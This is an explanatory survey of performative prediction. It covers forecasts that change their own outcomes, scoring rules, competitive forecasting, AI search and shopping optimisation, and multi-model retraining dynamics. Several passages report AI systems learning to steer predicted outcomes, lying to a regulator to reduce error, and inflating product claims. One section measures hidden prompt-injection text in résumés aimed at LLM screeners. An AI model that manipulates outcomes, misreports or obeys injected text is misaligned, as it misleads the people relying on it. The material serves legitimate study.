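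To see how large the distortions might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random ways an audience could react to a forecast with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulated reactions were not based on real audiences, so the average shows only that large distortions can occur without an unusual reaction.

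Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to forecasts. But these rules must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for one near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the best-scoring forecast's error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where forecasts can be audited.

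### When training would teach a system to steer

An AI system that chooses forecasts for their effect on the outcome must somehow have benefited from doing so or worked out that it would. Ordinary training on past data provides no such benefit, because the system's predictions can't change what has already happened. If a bank in the data failed, training moves the prediction towards failure.

Feedback during deployment can have either effect, depending on how the developer uses it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that a system still tends towards self-consistent forecasts if each update moves the forecast towards the outcome that followed it. If a newspaper's system announced 0.9, 74 percent of such banks would fail, so the update would lower the forecast, which would eventually settle at 0.5. A system that instead tries different forecasts,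 records the score each one earned, and repeats the best would choose 0 or 1, because both score better than 0.5. Some standard methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) work this way.

Selecting among models can also reward steering the outcome, even if the training of each model does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a program that predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.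 With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction, because copies that happened to make it had smaller errors afterwards and were kept.

Selection was not always necessary. In a second test, giving up some reward in one round brought a larger reward in the next, and the researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's reward. Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, still made the sacrifice 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because the program usually repeated its last choice, it credited each sacrifice with the larger reward that the previous sacrifice had produced.

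Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Recommenders trained with population-based training were more accurate, but they also changed readers' interests and the mix of visitors faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner gave up benefited the next one to arrive. This nearly eliminated steering in the simple tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but it did not work on the simulated news site.

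A system that searches over its possible outputs can choose forecasts that raise its own score without having been rewarded for such forecasts before. If it can predict how depositors will react to each forecast, it can calculate the expected scores and publish the forecast with the highest. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that a developer might build in such a search or a system might learn it. He also warns that training on past data does not determine how a system will behave once it can tell that its forecasts affect outcomes. In training, a system that reports what it expects and a system that maximises its score would produce the same forecasts, because neither can change the past.

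Many systems will probably do little steering, because most forecasts only slightly affect what they predict and a system may need many trials to learn that steering improves its accuracy. In the bank example, a forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 0.5 by 0.05 on average, but its error in any one case is either 0 or 1. A system would need about 250 similar banks before that advantage was twice as large as its standard error, the typical size of the variation due to chance. No newspaper will cover that many comparable bank runs. A recommender, however, may make that many predictions in a second, and its owner may try several versions on live users and keep the most accurate. Choosing versions this way is the kind of selection that rewarded steering in the experiments, even if the owner trained every version on old records.

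The risk that a model will influence the outcome it is graded on depends more on how it is trained and selected than on the goal of accuracy. Recommenders selected for their live results are the most concerning, and a model fitted once to old records is the least, unless it is capable enough to plan. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that this kind of steering can happen, but they used very simple programs in environments built to reward it, so we can't infer from them how often it happens in commercial systems.

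### Making forecasters compete

One remedy is to ask what would happen under each possible response instead of asking for a single forecast. If a forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's response, a forecast for each rescue plan should not affect what happens under that plan, but it can still influence which plan the regulator chooses. Boeken and colleagues found that these conditional forecasts can ensure that a correct forecast exists, but that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail to elicit it.

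Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In a version recast as a bank rescue, a regulator chooses between plan A, which gives the bank a 50 percent chance of surviving, and plan B, which gives it a 25 percent chance. An honest forecaster would lead the regulator to choose A and have an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that A offers only a 20 percent chance, but reports honestly on B, leads the regulator to choose B and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. The lie goes undetected because the regulator never tries A.

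Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent a lone forecaster from lying if the regulator always picks the plan that looks best. The regulator could sometimes choose at random, so that any lie might be exposed, but it would then risk choosing even the worst plans. It could also reward the forecaster for good results instead of accuracy, but only if it could specify in advance how good every result would be.

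Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one only for being more accurate than the others. With two, the score is

my score = rival's error − my error

If both are honest, each scores zero under either plan. Neither gains by steering the regulator to B, because that would reduce both errors equally. Suppose instead that both claim that A offers a 20 percent chance, and that the regulator believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. Either one can then score better by telling the truth, because the regulator would choose A and the honest forecaster's expected error would be 0.09 lower than the liar's. If both exaggerate the chances of B, either can switch to an honest forecast for B. The other's exaggeration still gets B chosen, and the honest forecaster again has the lower expected error.

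Hudson proved that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the regulator chooses the same plan in every equilibrium under this arrangement as it would have chosen with full knowledge. All the forecasters are honest about that plan. They gain nothing by lying about the plans it rejects, although the rule doesn't always punish such lies. The result still holds when the regulator averages the forecasts of two forecasters, provided its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee, so developers are unlikely to arrive at such a rule by accident.

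Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user mostly chose the actions that looked best in a model's forecasts, and Hudson deliberately rewarded the model during training for influencing this choice. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate about the rest, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition under a zero-sum score, accuracy improved across all the actions and the user's results kept getting better.

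In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer outcomes. Making two slightly different forecasts from the same model compete reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. Because both forecasts came from one model, the experiments hardly tested what happens when competing forecasters have different information.

The incentive to lie can return when forecasters have different information. Suppose one forecaster knows the true chances of both rescue plans, while the other knows nothing and always says 50 percent. They do equally well under plan A, because 50 percent is correct. Under plan B, the informed forecaster's expected error is 0.0625 lower, so it benefits if the regulator chooses B. If the regulator averages the two forecasts, the informed forecaster can get B chosen by falsely claiming that A offers a 20 percent chance.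 Hudson leaves open whether any arrangement can guarantee honesty when forecasters have different information.

Another objection is that the theorem covers only influence through the regulator's decision. A forecaster who can also affect the bank directly still has a reason to do so. Suppose both forecasters would honestly say 50 percent. One could instead announce certain failure and then start a run by spreading rumours. If the bank failed, that forecaster's error would be 0 and the rival's 0.25. Competition doesn't cancel this gain, because the run makes one forecast more accurate than the other. A program that can only output forecasts can't do this, but an AI agent that also trades or sends messages can.

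### Accurate forecasts and bad outcomes

Steering can sometimes improve outcomes. Tsoy and colleagues consider a company that estimates how often its drug works, when patients' belief in the drug makes it work better. Suppose the drug would help 60 percent of patients if the company published an honest estimate, and every ten points added to the estimate raise the real rate by four. The estimate with the lowest expected error is 80 percent, which misleads patients but raises the share the drug helps to 68 percent. If the honest figure were 40 percent, a company minimising expected error would publish 20 percent, and the drug would help only 32 percent. Minimising error pushes the real rate towards 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer, regardless of what is good for patients.

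The effects differ when people do the opposite of what is forecast, as when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy. If drivers have time to adapt before the app updates its forecast, an app that minimises its error spreads traffic more evenly between two roads than having no forecasts would. If the app updates quickly and drivers respond strongly, traffic can swing back and forth between the roads. An app that ignored its own influence on drivers could do worse. Tsoy and colleagues found that, in the long run, it would shift traffic further from its original pattern than one that accounted for that influence.

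An honest forecast can also be harmful when more than one forecast would turn out to be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which this is true of forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run. The 10 and 90 percent forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09. Repeated retraining would settle at 10 percent if the first forecast was below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it was above.

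*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) shows that pursuing accuracy can lead to the worst of several correct forecasts. In the paper's collective-action game, each person starts with, say, $100 and can contribute $20 to prevent a disaster. If too few people contribute, there is a 40 percent chance that everyone loses the $100. Contributing therefore pays only when exactly one more contribution is needed. Everyone sees a forecast of who will contribute and, in the simplest version of the game, believes it.

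Suppose a group of 100 people needs 50 contributors. If the forecast lists exactly 50 people as contributors, each of them expects 49 others to contribute and sees that the group needs one more, so all 50 pay. The other 50 see that enough people are contributing and keep their money. The forecast comes true and the group is safe. If the forecast lists nobody, each person sees that a single contribution would be useless, so nobody pays and this forecast comes true too.

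When a project needs 50 contributors from a group of 100, a system that retrains on the last round's behaviour almost always ends up predicting that nobody will contribute. If it first predicts 49 contributors, each of those 49 sees only 48 others and gives up, while each of the remaining 51 sees 49 others and contributes to reach the threshold. The system then predicts those 51, each of whom decides that the others are enough, and nobody contributes from then on. Any other starting number except 50 leads to zero contributors immediately. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely at the start, the group succeeds in one case out of 101. Góis and colleagues proved that the chance of success shrinks as the group grows, while the forecasts become perfectly accurate within a few rounds.

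A collapse this complete requires people who trust the forecast fully and contribute only when their group is exactly one contributor short. Góis and colleagues relaxed the assumption of full trust in simulations of 20 people in a network, whose trust rose and fell with the accuracy of past forecasts. Systems trained for accuracy still produced very few contributions unless groups needed only 20 or 30 percent of their members to contribute. Systems trained to help groups succeed did better, but their forecasts were less accurate, which limited how far they could steer people before losing their trust. These systems also had the formula people used to decide, which a real forecaster would not have.

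When several different forecasts would each come true if published, a forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, so Góis and colleagues argue that aiming only for accuracy is not neutral. During a pandemic, a forecaster could avoid choosing by publishing a separate projection for each way the public might respond, but they warn that people may ignore such a complicated message.

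## Competition among those being scored

A bank can lend to every applicant who reaches its cutoff, but only one page can rank first in a search. Publishers, sellers and job applicants who compete for limited places have to respond to their rivals as well as to the model.

### Two publishers and ten visits

Suppose two publishers have equally good pages on the same subject, and an AI search engine sends them a total of ten visits a day. Either publisher can edit its page to suit the engine's model, which costs as much as one visit a day is worth and doesn't make the page more useful to readers. If both or neither edit, each gets five visits. If only one edits, it gets eight and the other gets two. The table shows their payoffs after the cost of editing, with publisher A's first.

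| | B does not edit | B edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A does not edit | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A edits | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B leaves its page alone, A earns 7 by editing and 5 by not editing. If B edits, A earns 4 by editing and 2 by not editing. A therefore does better by editing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both edit and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 5 each if neither had edited. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

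Making editing easier can leave both publishers worse off. An edit always wins a publisher three visits, so if it took effort worth four visits, neither would edit and each would keep its payoff of 5. If a tool cuts that effort from four to one, both edit, their gains cancel out, and each is left with 4.

Publishers that compete every day might hold back for fear of retaliation. Suppose each of two publishers will leave its page alone until the other edits, and will then edit its own page and never change it back. Editing first gains 2 on the first day and loses 1 on every later day, so holding back is worthwhile if each publisher values a visit tomorrow at least two thirds as much as a visit today. Hu modeled the manipulation of AI search as a repeated game of this kind in 2025, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies. Such restraint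 is harder to sustain among thousands of publishers who can't easily tell which rivals have edited.

The incentive to edit also remains when more pages compete, although it is easy to miss. Suppose ten equally good pages compete for rank, edited pages always rank above unedited ones, and the order is otherwise random.

| Pages edited | Average change for edited pages | Average change for the rest |
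| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | up 4.5 places | down 0.5 |
| 5 | up 2.5 places | down 2.5 |
| 8 | up 1 place | down 4 |
| 10 | none | (no pages left) |

The average rise of edited pages shrinks to zero as more publishers edit, because ten pages can't all move up. But a publisher that starts editing improves its expected rank by 4.5 places, whether it is the first to do so or the last. An experiment that only measures how far edited pages rise from their starting positions will therefore show the gain disappearing, even when any publisher that stopped editing would expect to rank lower.

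### Optimising pages for AI search

AI search engines such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search retrieve a set of pages, and a language model then writes an answer from them with citations. Editing pages so that the model cites them more prominently is called generative engine optimisation. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, as does the often-repeated claim that the practice can raise a page's visibility by up to 40 percent. Martinez points out that this figure applies only to pages already among the five given to the model. Visibility here means the share of the answer's words attributed to a page, with earlier words counting for more. These shares always add up to the same total, so when some pages gain, others lose. When the edits added references, the page ranked fifth gained 115 percent and the page ranked first lost 30 percent.

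*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of rewriting a page on six kinds of content, including retail products, books and news. It used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, and measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and content produced a statistically significant improvement, and the largest gain was about a third of a place. Placing a retail page at the top of the model's input moved its citation up 2.8 places. The order in which the search engine supplied the pages thus mattered far more than their wording. On a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of the rewrites helped significantly, and all lowered the average position of retail products.

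Puerto and colleagues then applied their two best methods to more and more of the ten competing documents. The average gain fell steadily and approached zero when all ten had the same treatment. They rightly describe the contest as congested and zero-sum, but the average gain across all competitors in a zero-sum contest is always zero. They measured only the rewritten pages, so their results don't show what would happen to a publisher who refused to rewrite.

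In a benchmark from August 2026, the incentive to edit a page did not weaken as more of its rivals were edited. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, gave a model five pages per query and rewrote up to four of a page's rivals. On their visibility score, an equal share is worth about 20. An unedited page scored 20.0 when no rivals had been edited and averaged 18.0 across all levels of competition. Adding statistics to the page raised its score by 3.1 points with no edited rivals and by an average of 3.7 points across all levels.

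When all four rivals had edited, pages that relied on a single method scored less than they would have if nobody had edited. Some rivals used stronger methods and gained what these pages lost, so the result is not quite the same as in the two-publisher game, where the cost of editing leaves both publishers worse off. The benchmark also leaves out that cost.

Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read the rival pages before choosing which edits to make. It scored 32.6 with no competition and lost only 11.4 percent of that when four rivals had edited. But none of the rivals used this method, and if all five competitors did, their average score would have to return to about 20. The method may also leave readers worse off, because a rating of how faithful the results were to the original page fell from 8.3 without editing to 4.9 with the new method. Sourirajan and colleagues reply that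 the rating can't distinguish invented claims from accurate additions.

The two benchmarks give different results for how well rewriting works, partly because one measures a page's share of the answer and the other measures how early the model cites the page. A model can write at length about a page that it cites last. Adding statistics increased a page's share in the first benchmark, but in the second it made the model cite pages later, by half a place for general web questions and 0.8 of a place for debates.

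Both benchmarks also start with pages that the search engine has already found. Martinez describes a larger test, SAGEO Arena, that included the search itself. Rewriting the body of a page made it about 9 percent less likely to be among the top 20 retrieved, and final citations fell by 6 percent.

There is little evidence that optimisation brings lasting traffic. In one study that Martinez reviews, visits from ChatGPT to a website rose 5.7-fold after its owner optimised some pages, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. The researchers estimated that optimisation increased visits 1.8-fold beyond that growth, but a placebo test suggested that this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

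### When publishers keep revising

Publishers can revise their pages in response to their rivals' changes, so competition may never settle, even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose an engine cites only the most relevant page, which gets ten visits a day, and each step towards relevance takes daily upkeep that the publisher values at one visit. Two publishers overtake each other in turn until one is nine steps from its original page, with a net gain worth one visit a day. The other cannot profit by going further, so it returns to its original page. The leader now needs only one step to stay ahead, so it abandons the other eight, and the two start overtaking each other again.

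Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, studied publishers who make any revision that raises their payoff, which is their share of citations minus a penalty for departing from what they originally wanted to publish. In simulations with five publishers, the publishers rarely stopped revising within 1,000 rounds when the most relevant page received all the credit. Two other rules, which divided credit among pages and gave more to better ones, usually led to a stable outcome, though less often when the model used only some of the pages to write its answer, as real search engines do. Dekel and colleagues proved that under one of these two rules, publishers always stop revising eventually if the model uses every page, but this guarantee fails if it uses only some.

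Stable outcomes were not necessarily better. The winner-takes-all rule usually produced more relevant answers and citations because it pushed publishers to compete hard, but it also led them to make more extreme revisions. When the answer depended entirely on the publishers' pages, it produced less relevant answers than softer rules did. The best rule therefore depends on how the engine's owner weighs the interests of readers against those of publishers.

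These simulated pages are points on a plane, and each publisher knows exactly what a revision will earn. Real publishers get much noisier feedback. One audit that Martinez cites found that 18 percent of the pages in Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45 percent for ordinary Google results.

### Rewarding added substance

Another approach is to let publishers compete but reward useful edits more than empty ones. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, first simulated what happens without such a reward. A publisher used an automatic tool to rewrite its pages over five rounds, while the platform warned its model about manipulation. The pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both the pages and the model's answers ended up worse than at the start.

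Under their proposal, the platform compares each page with its earlier version and calculates

score = suspicion − credit

Suspicion rises when the changes match patterns the platform has seen in earlier manipulation. A page earns credit, up to a cap, for each checkable fact that the original supports and the rewrite makes more prominent. In an example about earbuds, the rewrite earns credit for mentioning the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight, but none for "industry-leading". The platform then puts pages with lower scores earlier in the model's input, the position that mattered so much in *C-SEO Bench*.

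Under a rule like this, an edit that brought out real facts could still win either of the two publishers three visits, while an empty edit would win none. Both would make the useful edit and still end up with 4, so they would face the same dilemma, but readers would gain something from their effort.

In the shopping simulations, rewritten pages had an average quality rating of 0.76 under the proposed rule and 0.72 to 0.74 under three ordinary defences. Answers scored 0.520 under the proposed rule and 0.506 to 0.515 under the other defences. These improvements are small, and language models did the rating.

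Xu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, on which their rule beats the best alternative by 12.1 percentage points on average. This measure adds the percentage of a rewritten page's visibility that the defence removes to the percentage by which the page's final visibility exceeds its original level. For a page that starts at 100, their shopping results with one model imply that a rewrite under the new rule would have reached about 119 without the defence, which lowered it to 102. Under the simple warning, the rewrite would have reached about 101, and the warning lowered it to 98. Much of the new rule's higher score therefore comes from rewrites that were more effective even without the defence. They may have been more effective because they had more substance, but this measure can't show whether that was the reason.

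When Xu and colleagues told the simulated publisher how the proposed rule worked, the rule's advantage shrank but did not disappear. Removing the suspicion penalty was more damaging, because the publisher then collected credit without restraint.

The rule's main weakness is that it rewards only facts already on the page. A publisher gets no credit for adding the results of new research, or for a new page, which has no earlier version. Accepting outside evidence would fix this, but a dishonest publisher could then create a second page to support its false claims. In the simulations, many fabrications escaped detection this way.

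### Sellers and AI shopping agents

Shops that sell through AI assistants also compete to be among the few products the assistant shows. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how Amazon's Rufus, ChatGPT's shopping feature and Google's AI Mode first retrieve some products and then choose among them. Google's system draws on 50 billion listings, but a shopper sees only a handful. If the assistant also makes the purchase, only one seller gets the sale.

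In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out how such agents choose. Each page showed eight versions of one product, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers created 500 pages and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. This let them isolate the effect of, say, a higher rating. They tested three models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

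The table shows how three changes would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models chose cheaper products more often, but position also strongly affected their choices. All three favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list instead of a web page.

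Because the models differ, a seller's sales may depend on which assistant its customers use. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 percent of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from preferring products in the bottom row to preferring those in the top row. A seller can therefore gain or lose customers overnight when a model is updated, even if its product and its rivals haven't changed.

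Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by rewriting its product description. They ran 200 trials with the original descriptions and gave the results to a second AI model, which rewrote one product's description under instructions not to invent features. When they repeated the same trials with the new text, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the combinations of product and model showed no statistically significant change, but the gains in the rest were large, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover.

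Only one seller in each category could respond, as in the case of the two-publisher game where only one publisher edits and earns 7. Every trial ended in a single purchase, so each sale that seller gained was one the other seven lost. Allouah and colleagues left open what would happen if all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions.

*Toolflation* (October 2026) describes an experiment that let all the sellers respond. Ten software tools that collect data from Amazon competed for customers, as did ten that collect data from Instagram. In each round, AI agents could rewrite the tools' descriptions for the sellers, and buying agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers' instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. Whichever of five models played the sellers, the agents rewrote their descriptions in most rounds and came to claim that the tools supplied more kinds of data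 than the original vendors had claimed. Buyers who see only descriptions cannot check such claims before they choose.

### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants compete for a fixed number of interviews, and some of them put text in their résumés that screening software can read but people can't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for such text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent. More than nine in ten of these contained hidden professional content, such as extra skills, rather than instructions to the model.

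In the records that go back furthest, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to 2023. It jumped to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. A second set of records, which begins in July 2024, shows a similar decline, from about 1.5 to 1.0 percent. The estimated number of these résumés in the second set still rose, because applications grew faster than the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about hiding text caused the jump and fear of being caught caused the decline, but they did not test either explanation. Applicants were already hiding text in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, probably to influence keyword searches.

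Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, but judging by their own checks, the true rate could be somewhat above or below 1 percent. They ran two detectors on a sample of about 62,000 résumés. The one they used for the estimate raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 cases that the other found. They also checked 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out many more misses.

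These records show how often applicants try to influence the software but not whether they succeed. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using invented résumés for an IT support job. A language model ranked ten equally qualified candidates, and the researchers varied how many résumés included a sentence meant to influence it. When only one did, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by about 4.1 places on average, close to the maximum possible average of 4.5. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, moved the candidate up by 0.6 or 2.4 places, depending on the wording.

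The gain shrank as more candidates tried it, and was close to zero once about eight of the ten did. Part of this decline was unavoidable, since eight candidates in a pool of ten can rise by at most one place on average. Baxi and colleagues did not measure what happened to the candidates who abstained, who may have had more to lose as the practice spread.

Real applicants are far from that point. If 1 percent of applicants do this independently of one another, an applicant who does it in a pool of ten will be the only one about 91 percent of the time. The experiment found the largest gains under these conditions.

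Baxi and colleagues also ranked mixed pools of five candidates with ten years of experience and five with only five years. When just one of the weaker candidates used the more effective wording, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that candidate 6.5 places higher on average. The five weaker candidates can't have averaged worse than eighth place beforehand, so those who used the wording must have finished between first and second on average. The researchers understate this result when they say that weaker candidates could "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gain was 2.6 places. The experiment covered one job and two models, and real employers may use several screening stages and human reviewers, so the effect on actual hiring could be much smaller.

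### Baseball's automated strike zone

In baseball, a call that helps the pitcher hurts the batter. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a "ball" if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. In 2024 South Korea's professional league became the first top-level league to have a machine make all these calls.

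This machine tracks the ball and calls a strike if any part of it crosses a rectangle whose height depends on the batter's registered height. Because the machine measures the ball's location instead of predicting an outcome, its calls stay accurate when pitchers change where they throw, whereas a lender's model can become less accurate when borrowers game it. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, reconstructed the official rule and found that it matched 98.6 percent of the machine's calls in each of its first three seasons, up from between 91 and 92 percent of human umpires' calls in the two seasons before.

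Cho and Lee used about 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026 to find out who lost from the change. Catchers lost the value of "framing", the skill of receiving a pitch so that the umpire is more likely to call it a strike. Framing had worked only because umpires made mistakes that a catcher could influence. Under human umpires, some catchers were consistently better at it than others. Estimates of a catcher's framing from alternating games in the same season correlated at 0.60 to 0.81. Under the machine, the differences between catchers were no more consistent than chance.

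Star batters also lost a small advantage. Human umpires had been 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike against them on pitches near the edge of the zone. Umpires had also favoured whichever side was behind in the count of balls and strikes. If the batter was well ahead, they called strikes on these close pitches 6.1 percentage points more often, and if the batter already had two strikes, they did so 6.7 points less often. The machine ended both habits. The effects on runs were small. Cho and Lee estimate that framing had been worth a few runs per catcher per season, and favourable calls about one run per star batter.

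The machine called more strikes at the top of the zone than umpires had, and pitchers adapted within a season. The share of high pitches rose from 30.2 percent in 2023 to 34.6 percent in 2024, then stayed near that level. Right-handed pitchers had already been throwing higher before the machine arrived, so it did not cause the whole increase. Left-handed pitchers had not, but they caught up in the first season.

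Batters' decisions about when to swing had not measurably changed, even by 2026. Cho and Lee explain the difference between pitchers and batters by what each could gain. A pitcher can plan before the game to throw higher, and the plan works against every batter. A batter has a fraction of a second to decide, and the new calls rarely affect any one batter. Even in the most affected pairing, left-handed pitchers against left-handed batters, the machine would have added only about one strike every 23 turns at bat. This fits the rule that people change their behaviour only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but the study did not measure the drawbacks for batters. The league switched every game to the machine at once and introduced other rules around the same time, such as a limit on the time between pitches. Cho and Lee therefore had to compare pitches and players that the new zone affected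 more with those it affected less.

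## Competition among those who deploy models

A bank's data can change because another bank has changed its model. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that tightens its cutoff and so sends more applicants to its rivals. Suppose two banks each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 10 percent would default. The first bank starts refusing 200 people because of something the second doesn't record, such as frequent job changes, and 30 percent of those people would default. If they all apply to the second bank, it has 1,200 applicants, of whom 160, or 13.3 percent, would default. Its model now underestimates the risk, even though the bank has changed nothing and nobody has gamed the model.

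Model owners can also affect each other without sharing customers. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) describes hedge funds that forecast the same prices. Each fund trades on its forecast, the trades move the prices, and the other funds then retrain their models on those prices.

### When several owners retrain together

Suppose the video site from the retraining example, which promotes a new kind of clip more when it forecasts more viewing, has a rival that does the same. Promotion on either site also leads people to look for the clips on the other. Average viewing on each site, in minutes a week, is

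10 + 0.3 × (its own forecast) + b × (the other site's forecast)

Each site retrains by using the latest viewing figure as its next forecast. If each site's effect on its own data, 0.3, were the only effect, the forecasts would settle within a few rounds, because a single model with squared error settles whenever that number is below 1. The table shows the forecast at both sites if they start from zero.

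| Version | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 46.4 |
| 6 | 41.0 | 61.1 |

With a cross effect of 0.6, the forecasts approach 100 minutes but take 44 rounds to close 99 percent of the gap. Without the other site, they would take four rounds. With a cross effect of 0.8, the forecasts grow without limit.

A general condition appeared in October 2026, from Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*. They collect the effects in a matrix Γ, a square table with one row and one column for each owner. Its entries are

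Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / μᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ is the most that the slope of owner i's loss can change when owner j's model changes by one unit, and μᵢ is the minimum curvature of owner i's loss. The entry is therefore an upper bound on how far owner i's best model can move when owner j's model moves by one unit. For the two sites, the diagonal entries are 0.3 and the others are b.

If b is 0.6 and both sites raise their forecasts by one minute, viewing on each rises by 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 minutes. If one site raises its forecast by a minute and the other lowers its own by a minute, viewing falls by 0.3 minutes on the first site and rises by 0.3 minutes on the second. The multipliers 0.9 and −0.3 are the eigenvalues of the matrix Γ, and ρ(Γ) is the larger of their absolute values. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that if ρ(Γ) is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and retraining reaches it from any starting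 point. When b is 0.8, ρ(Γ) is 1.1, so their result no longer guarantees this.

Cross effects are most destabilizing when they run in both directions. If two owners have the same effect on their own data, ρ(Γ) is that effect plus the square root of the product of the two cross effects. Suppose each site's effect on its own data is 0.3, and a large site has a cross effect of 5 on a small one, but the small site has none on the large one. Then ρ(Γ) is 0.3 and both sites settle, but the small site's error can rise first. If the large site's forecast is off by one minute, the small site's is off by 5 minutes in the next round, then by 3, 1.35 and 0.54.

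Earlier tests added up the strength of all the effects and ignored who affected whom. For example, four model owners in a ring, each affecting only the next with a strength of 0.6, fail the condition that Zhang and colleagues use. They still settle, because their ρ(Γ) is 0.6, well below 1.

### What happens above the threshold

The result for values of ρ(Γ) above 1 is much weaker. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed a family of cases in which the correct models depend on a hidden fact about the population, and the data are too noisy to reveal it quickly. Whatever method the owners use, their total excess loss grows in proportion to time, even if they pool their data. But the proof covers only a limited number of rounds (5 when ρ(Γ) is 1.1 and 50 when it is 1.01), and it assumes more noise the closer ρ(Γ) is to 1. It rules out a guarantee that covers every case above 1, but some of those cases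 may still go well.

Some systems above the threshold still settle, because Γ includes the size of each effect but not its direction. Suppose promotion on site A raises viewing on site B by 0.8 minutes per minute forecast, while promotion on site B lowers viewing on site A by the same amount. ρ(Γ) is still 1.1, but the two effects counteract each other, and the swings in the forecasts shrink by about 15 percent a round.

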